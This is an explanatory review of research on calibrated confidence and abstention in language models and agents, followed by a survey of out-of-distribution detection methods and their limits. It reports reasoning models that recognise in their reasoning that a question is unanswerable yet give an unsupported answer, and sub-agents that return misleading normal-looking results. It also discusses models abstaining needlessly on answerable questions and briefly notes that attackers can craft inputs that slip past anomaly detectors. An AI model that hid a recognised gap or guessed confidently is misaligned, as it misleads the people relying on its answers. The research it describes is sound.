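Reinforcement learning usually gives a reasoning model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer, analyses how uncertain it is and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is then:

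reward = correctness − (correctness − *q*)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, so the second term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 0.6 gives it the highest possible average, 0.36, because it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong. If it reports 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20.

Rewarding calibration alone would give the highest score to deliberately wrong answers reported with 0% confidence. RLCR gives them zero. If the model accurately reports that an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the answer scores *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds for other penalties of limited size. The result does not hold for the common logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer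 accurately reported at 60% would score about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

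| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

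When the model was trained with ordinary rewards, its stated confidence distinguished correct answers from errors no better than chance. RLCR fixed most of this with hardly any loss of accuracy. The new reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

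The improvement only partly carried over to the other datasets, where an ECE of 0.21 was half that of the untrained model but still too high for anyone to take the percentages literally. On some of those datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%. RLCR also wasn't always the best at spotting errors. After training on maths problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.67 on similar problems, against 0.78 for the second model. A developer can turn RLCR's percentages into abstentions by adding a threshold. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline for comparison with models trained to abstain directly.

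### What the training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, help explain why calibration training carries over so unevenly. They trained ten open-weight models, each with a probe attached, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. The test questions came from topics missing from the training set. Before this training, when the models were asked for a percentage, their answers had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 using the probes' predictions. Part of that improvement may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, since the researchers made this change at the same time as the training.

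They then checked whether the trained confidence tracked the model's accuracy or its output consistency. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency means how concentrated its probabilities are, regardless of which option gets the most. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is about 88%.

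On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B. On medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the same model's confidence followed the consistency of its answers (0.94) more closely than their accuracy (0.81). It was therefore highly confident on many questions where it consistently picked the same wrong option. Across the ten models and more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more confidence reflected consistency.

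Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to detect how settled their own answer is, and also learned which kinds of question they tend to get right. The first ability appears early in training and works on any subject. The second takes longer to learn and helps only with similar questions.

This would explain why confident errors can go undetected outside the training domain. Only the second ability can expose them, and it doesn't transfer. A model can also learn falsehoods from its training text as firmly as facts. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model.

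That may be too pessimistic. Tan and colleagues' probes still detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on a dataset they weren't trained on, so the activations contain some information about these errors. Those probes had an easier task, since they read the activations after the model had answered and the only errors in their training data were repeated ones. Both experiments also used fairly small models, and Yax and colleagues didn't let theirs reason before answering. A model that can work through a problem or look up a source may detect a false answer that it would otherwise repeat.

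## Abstention by language models and agents: experiments

A model that abstains decides whether to answer, instead of giving the reader an answer with a confidence score and letting them decide whether to use it. It sometimes abstains for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. For example, if a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give, the model can't calculate the dose without the dog's weight, however extensive its medical knowledge.

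*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some are a matter of taste. In others, the answer may have changed since the model was trained, or the user has left out a necessary detail. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background from ordinary maths and science problems and keeping only the final question.

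A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail and pointing out the false premise. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The datasets also contain answerable questions, which made it possible to measure precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

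Recall ranged from almost perfect on a list of famous unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and o1, so the scores are out of date, but the finding about reasoning models has held up better.

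### Reasoning training and missing information

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of their extra training. Letting one reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

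Checkpoints from the training of Tülu 3, an open model, help locate the cause. Training on example conversations and on human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced it. One would expect this if every training problem has an answer, because the model is then never rewarded for saying that a problem has none.

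More recent models show the same pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of reasoning and chat models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing. The chat models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose responses the researchers analysed. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more for unanswerable ones.

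A judge model located the first mention of missing information within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning, so the extra writing isn't a search for the gap. The models continued reasoning after that point and often answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't report it.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, notices that a question is unanswerable but answers it anyway. One question asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the price only for the minutes after the sixteenth. On 404 unanswerable questions, the model's reasoning identified the problem with the question nearly 80% of the time. In 42.7% of those cases, it still gave an unsupported answer, so the problem was visible in the reasoning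 but not in the answer.

Monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answer causes false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge both, it detected more uncertainty but precision fell, especially for a model trained to keep questioning its own work.

Li and Gu changed the behaviour with ten training updates on the payphone problem alone. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. They then trained the original model to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the copy's, so that it would behave as if it had been given the instruction.

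| Qwen3-4B | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Among problems the model recognised as unanswerable, the share it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. When the researchers put the missing price back into the training problem, the improvement disappeared. A probe fitted to the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.96 both before and after training. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responds to missing information without changing its ability to detect it. The evidence covers only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and on the smallest of them the method worked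 less well than adding the instruction to the prompt.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a reward that penalizes reasoning after the first mention of missing information. It increased abstention by 14.7% on average, shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. Models could have avoided the penalty by mentioning the gap later, but they didn't. A simpler reward for correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy. Much of the improvement may therefore come from simply including unanswerable questions in training.

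### Robots that act on unclear instructions

A robot that should have abstained may act on its mistake before anyone can correct it. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as planners that turn a photo and an instruction into steps for a robot arm. They designed all 6,069 pairs of images and instructions in the test so that the robot should abstain and, where useful, ask a question.

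Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the pairs, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. On average, six models abstained most often (41.3%) when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, such as a rubber duck. They abstained least often (2.6%) when several objects fitted the description, as with "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks.

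The researchers had another model sort GPT-5.4's failures into groups. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of the possible targets without asking. In 430 cases it invented a target, and in 188 it planned to squeeze or lift something to learn a property that the robot had no sensor to measure. More reasoning again reduced abstention in the GPT-5.4 family.

The 2.6% probably overstates the problem. If any block would do, many people would want the robot to just pick one. The labels also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the photos, which fixed rules and templates turned into instructions. If Claude missed an object, the resulting instruction could in fact be reasonable.

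Telling the planner that it could abstain, and when to do so, raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low default rates therefore come mostly from how the models interpret the task. But every item in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that always abstained would score 100%. The results don't show how many sensible instructions the prompted planners would refuse.

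### Knowledge questions with a penalty for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on questions that do have answers. It uses 6,000 short questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't look anything up, and they are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero.

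When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest reasoning setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between 4.8 and 67. Scores on the public and private questions are almost the same, which is some evidence that models haven't just memorised the public ones.

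The two figures for Claude Fable 5.2 also show how it behaves when it doesn't know the answer. If it answers 79% of questions correctly and its net score is 67, it answers about 12% wrongly. The other 9% are abstentions or partly right answers. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (12 divided by 21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be from 51% to 63%.

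Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate, 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But its net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so it gets at most about two-thirds of the questions right.

Which model is better depends on L, the number of points lost for a wrong answer. The table is based on the assumption, made for illustration, that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of questions right. It is then wrong on 4% of the other 40%, or 1.6% of all questions.

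| | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (60% assumed) | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 55 | 46 |

On these numbers, Claude Fable 5.2 is better for trivia but worse wherever an error does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model a good choice either. The third-lowest rate, 8%, is that of LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small presumably stores far fewer facts and has a low rate because it declines many questions.

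### Mistaking familiarity for knowledge

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) identifies one way a model can fail to abstain when it lacks the answer. The paper traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asks this model a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features that respond to well-known people and things suppress that group, and the model then answers.

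The model can therefore name basketball as Michael Jordan's sport and decline to name one for Michael Batkin, a person the researchers made up. When they switched on the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that the features help cause the decision whether to answer.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. Expert questions about well-known subjects, like many of those in AA-Omniscience, seem likely to cause the same error. But the researchers studied only one model from 2024 on a few prompts, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism accounts for the 12% of wrong answers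 from Claude Fable 5.2. It also doesn't explain the payphone problem, where what is missing already appears in the model's reasoning.

### Rewarding a safe fallback

Reinforcement learning that rewards only success encourages guessing. Arora and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, giving some reward for abstaining, can go badly wrong, and they developed a method called GracefulRL to prevent this. In their scheme, a success earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns an amount *c* in between. Depending on the task, the fallback could be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or passing the work to another model. Like partial credit for abstaining on a test, *c* works as a confidence threshold, and setting it to 0.8 is equivalent to L = 4.

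The usual way to train on such rewards is with a policy gradient. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds 10% of the time. Trying the task gets an average reward of 0.1 and falling back gets 0.4, so training makes the model fall back more often. Falling back is the better choice at the model's current success rate, but practice might have raised that rate well above 40%, and the model now practises less and less. Once it always falls back, every attempt gets 0.4, so training has no above-average attempts to make more likely. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes, so training can barely change a model that falls back 99% of the time.

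They saw this in a maze where the agent could head for a distant goal or a safe square that was easy to reach. With *c* at 0.3 or more, the agent trained by the ordinary method soon went to the safe square every time. At 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. Only a narrow range of values in between gave a mixture of the two behaviours, and performance there soon stopped improving.

GracefulRL replaces the average reward with a different quantity to maximise:

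(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so the first term heavily penalizes a success rate near zero. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% increases that term as much as raising it from 20% to 40%. The second term similarly penalizes a model that nearly always makes errors.

For example, suppose that *c* is 0.4 and a model responds to the same problem 32 times, falling back 30 times, succeeding once and failing once. Under the ordinary method, the success raises the model's tendency to try about 1.5 times as much as the error lowers it, so the model learns to try more often only if more than about 40% of its tries succeed. With the logarithms, and ignoring a small smoothing constant, the success counts about 19 times as much as the error, so one success in 20 tries is enough.

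The batch does need to contain a success. In the maze, with *c* at 0.8, GracefulRL also collapsed into always falling back when the agent made 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it made 64.

For the main test, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, adding one of five sentences to each, so that a user could later choose how cautious the model should be. The sentences ranged from an instruction always to attempt an answer (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, switching the same trained model to the most cautious instruction cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. GracefulRL also gave more right answers at a given error rate than a threshold combined with RLCR, the training method that rewards calibrated confidence.

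The model is still less cautious than its setting implies. When told always to try, it made 79.1% errors, so it solved at most 20.9% of the problems, and therefore at most 17.8% when told to be careful. It made 8.9% errors when careful, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, although a threshold of 0.8 should allow only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right. The logarithms may be partly responsible. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the threshold rule at *c* = 0.8 is never to try, but the new objective is highest when the model tries about 22% of the time.

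Caution can also raise the success rate. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model trained with no reward for falling back won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors came mostly late in the game, when gambling was the only way left to earn a reward. With *c* at 0.5, GracefulRL won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained with the ordinary policy gradient and the same *c* learned never to finish a game.

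Arora and colleagues haven't tested GracefulRL on coding agents or other long tasks, where a safe fallback would be most valuable and is hardest to define. Their language models had at most 4 billion parameters, and training relied on tasks whose outcomes a program could check. They also didn't study training on attempts made by an older version of the model, which is a common way to save time.

### Needless abstention

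A model that never answers will abstain on every unanswerable question, so a benchmark needs to penalise needless abstention. AA-Omniscience gives a model that always abstains a score of zero. That score would have ranked fourth at launch, which reflects the other models' low scores more than the scoring method. No real model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

AbstentionBench includes answerable questions to detect unnecessary abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging abstention raised recall without a significant loss of precision. The same approach can reduce accuracy on other tasks. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AbstentionBench's abstention prompting with GPT-5.1 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against supplied evidence that is sometimes insufficient. GPT-5.1's abstention rate rose from 32% to 84%, while its accuracy,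 which gives credit for appropriate abstentions, fell from 63% to 40%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, the prompt raised abstention only from 0.1% to 2%. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction tuned on one kind of question will suit another.

Nguyen and colleagues' method creates three versions of a question and its evidence, replacing the names with invented ones. The model answers each version, and the invented names in its answers are changed back to the real ones. If fewer than two of the three answers match the model's original answer, the system abstains, since the model was probably relying on what it remembered about the names. On FaithEval questions that all called for abstention, the method raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate from 5% to 70%, while on HotpotQA the rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. The method is most useful for questions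 about named people, places and organisations, and it requires several extra queries.

A model can raise its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by abstaining more often, even if it gets no better at recognising unanswerable questions. On a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. When Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, its average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. Some of the judgement the model learned in maths may have carried over to history and medicine, but abstaining more often could also have raised the average.

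### Abstention inside larger systems

In many commercial systems, one model coordinates several smaller ones, and the user never sees what the smaller ones produce. *EARS* (Xie, Lu et al., 2026) describes an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify. A merchant asked it for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The smaller model that searches the customer records cannot filter by sex or age, so it searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old" and found none. The coordinator told the merchant there were no such customers. The query was valid and the search ran normally, so the coordinator had no sign that anything was wrong.

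Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to report to the coordinator when they couldn't handle a request and why. The request might be ambiguous, lack information, need a feature the sub-agent didn't have, or belong with another sub-agent. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, pass the request on or explain what is possible. The researchers used four language models to label about 14,000 past requests for training, and accepted an abstention label only when all four agreed.

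The share of sub-agent responses that passed the automatic checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%, a much smaller gain than prompting gave the robot planners. Nearly all the improvement came from the customer-search sub-agent, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The pass rate stayed the same for the sales-statistics sub-agent, where fewer than 2% of requests called for abstention.

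The human evaluation is better evidence than the automatic check, because the check was based on one of the four labelling models. Outside experts compared the old and new systems on 2,000 real requests from June 2026, and the success rate rose from 71.5% to 84%. When a sub-agent abstained, it was right to do so 93% of the time, but it abstained in only 70% of the cases where it should have. In the other 30%, the coordinator still received a normal-looking result.

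## Recognising unfamiliar inputs: experiments

When a model fails to abstain, as the Shopify sub-agents sometimes did, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection might still raise an alarm by checking the model's inputs separately.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in how they look or in what they show. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the right answers stay the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a classifier of animal photos receives cartoons. In a semantic shift, the inputs show something the system wasn't trained to recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier has no right answer to give, so the best outcome is an alarm. If it received a cartoon dog instead, most users would want it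 to recognise the dog.

Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD inputs. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near inputs as those that differ from the training data only in subject, and far inputs as those that also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), photos of apples and bottles are near and handwritten digits are far. This distinction doesn't work well for ImageNet, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 varied classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts the ImageNet test sets by how poorly detectors performed on them, so the near inputs there are harder to detect by definition.

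### Four detectors

An image classifier turns a picture into activations, often around a thousand numbers in its second-to-last layer. It uses these to compute a raw score for each class, and a step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the likeliest class:

MSP(x) = max over classes k of p(k | x)

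This method flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a starting point for others to improve on, although they knew the probabilities were misleading on their own. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually received even higher confidence, so MSP still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

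*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses the raw scores f(k) instead of the probabilities:

E(x) = −ln(sum over classes k of e^f(k))

Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy is a sign of an unfamiliar one. Suppose a two-class network gives one image raw scores of 8 and 2 and another image 3 and −3. The gap is 6 for both images, so both have an MSP of 99.8%. Their energies are −8 and −3, so the second image looks less familiar.

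The other two detectors use the activations. The nearest-neighbour method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each image's list of activations to length one and measures its distance to that of the k-th closest training image, for a chosen k. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) picks the threshold from a sorted list of these distances for a reference set, much as conformal methods do for anomaly alarms.

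The Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for this purpose, takes into account how activations normally vary together:

D(x) = min over classes c of (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Here a is the list of activations for the new input, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is a table of variances and covariances around those averages, shared by all classes. (Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but the ranking is the same.)

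Suppose there are only two activations and one class, with its average at (10, 10). Each activation has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an input that differs from the average by u in one activation and v in the other, the formula becomes:

D = (5u² − 8uv + 5v²)/9

An image at (13, 7) has u = 3 and v = −3, so D = (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18. An image at (13, 13) is the same straight-line distance from the average, but its D is (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. The image at (13, 7) is unusual because one activation rose while the other fell. If familiar images followed a two-dimensional bell curve, 37% of them would score above 2 and only about 1 in 8,000 above 18.

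The method can also help find planted faults, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) warns that attackers can craft inputs whose activations look normal.

### Benchmark results

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's early experiments, MSP separated CIFAR-10 photos from photos of landscapes and rooms with an AUROC of 0.95. Applied to a classifier of film reviews, it detected product reviews equally well. It did much worse when the new data were similar to the training data. With a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it detected words from blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

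Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. The table shows AUROCs for the four detectors described above.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

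No method was best in every test. ASH was the best detector for a standard ImageNet network, scoring 0.78 on near inputs and 0.96 on far ones, but it scored 0.75 on near inputs for CIFAR-10, well below MSP.

Mahalanobis distance comes last in every column, but its performance depends heavily on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two networks with ImageNet accuracies of 87.1% and 84.5%. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the detector missed 58% of unfamiliar images on the more accurate network and 31% on the other. They traced the difference to the norm of the activation lists (their length as vectors), which on the more accurate network varied much more than a bell curve allows. An image that produces weak activations, such as a plain black square, has a small norm and gets a low distance, so the detector treats it as familiar.

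Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every list to length one before computing anything. On the network that had missed 58%, the share fell to 31%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average share of missed images was:

| Detector | Missed at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
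| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The scaling helped on 41 of the 44 networks, and on the best network Mahalanobis++ missed 17.7% of unfamiliar inputs. This is a real improvement from one line of arithmetic, but a 5% false alarm rate is high for most uses. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with the average performance of Mahalanobis++ catches 65 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine is correct.

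Mistakes in the tests can distort these scores. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and recorded an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs produced only one warning of this kind, on a pair that is difficult anyway. A more common problem is that standard test sets contain some images of familiar classes. Müller and Hein note that this is true of most of those in OpenOOD, and that it makes good detectors look worse than they are.

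### The likelihood paradox

Generative models can fail completely at recognising unfamiliar images, even though they seem better suited to the task than classifiers. A generative model learns how likely every possible image is, so it should assign a low likelihood to images unlike its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, and tested it on street photos of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photos needed 3.464 bits and house numbers only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 photo.

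Two other kinds of generative model made the same error, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help. The error didn't occur in reverse, when a model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the colour values. The two datasets have similar averages, but the house-number images vary less in colour. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so data that cluster near the middle get a higher density than data drawn from the curve itself. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. An image of a single colour needed just 0.589 bits. The mathematical argument is an approximation for a simplified version of one type of model, but it correctly predicts which datasets get the higher likelihood.

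When images have thousands of dimensions, the most likely ones can be images that never occur in the training data. Suppose 3,072 numbers each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The most likely outcome is that all of them are 0, yet the sum of their squares almost always lies between 2,800 and 3,350, because the region around the peak is so small that almost nothing falls in it. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its likelihood is high. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, that these lead to different alarms, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

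They also argue that likelihood is the wrong quantity even in one dimension. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, each with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A model centred far to the left would fit the familiar data badly but rank the inputs as well as possible. To tell which inputs are probably unfamiliar, a detector needs to compare their likelihood under both curves, but developers usually know only the familiar one.

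### Limits on any detector

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no detector can be guaranteed to work without restrictions on what the unfamiliar data may be. They call detection learnable if some algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the lowest achievable error as the amount of training data grows. The rate at which it does so must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

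An algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot always find the best detector when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar photos are grey and blurry. The detector should flag such photos if unfamiliar inputs are common and half of them look the same, but let them through if no unfamiliar input does. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can get both right.

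Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be impossible to learn, because any finite training set is consistent with many boundaries between them. Fang and colleagues show that without overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also found more favourable conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally.

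Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can depend on the case. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs wasn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of known minimum width separates the two. A detector can then accept only inputs within that width of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, so the theorem helps explain why such methods can work. In practice, nobody can measure the gap for inputs that haven't arrived yet.

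### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss many silent failures. The ImageNet network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison misclassifies about 24% of familiar test images, and a perfect detector would flag none of them. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images could catch at most 5 of the roughly 24 errors in every 100 familiar images.

Systems can also answer correctly on inputs that look new. Zhang and colleagues added blurred photos, drawings and other altered images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the familiar test set, and counted any alarm on them as a false alarm. The network still classified 54% of the enlarged set correctly. The AUROC of MSP on near inputs fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. A user who discarded every flagged image would therefore lose many correct answers.

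Li and colleagues argue that common detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. Scores based on activations measure whether an input produces unusual activations, and scores based on probabilities measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source.

To show the problem with activations, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.54. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs. Even when a network has useful features, the detector has to find them among many irrelevant ones. Using only the activation patterns that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones raised the AUROC by more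 than 10 points on average. But the patterns chosen for one set made detection worse on others, and developers don't know in advance which set they will face.

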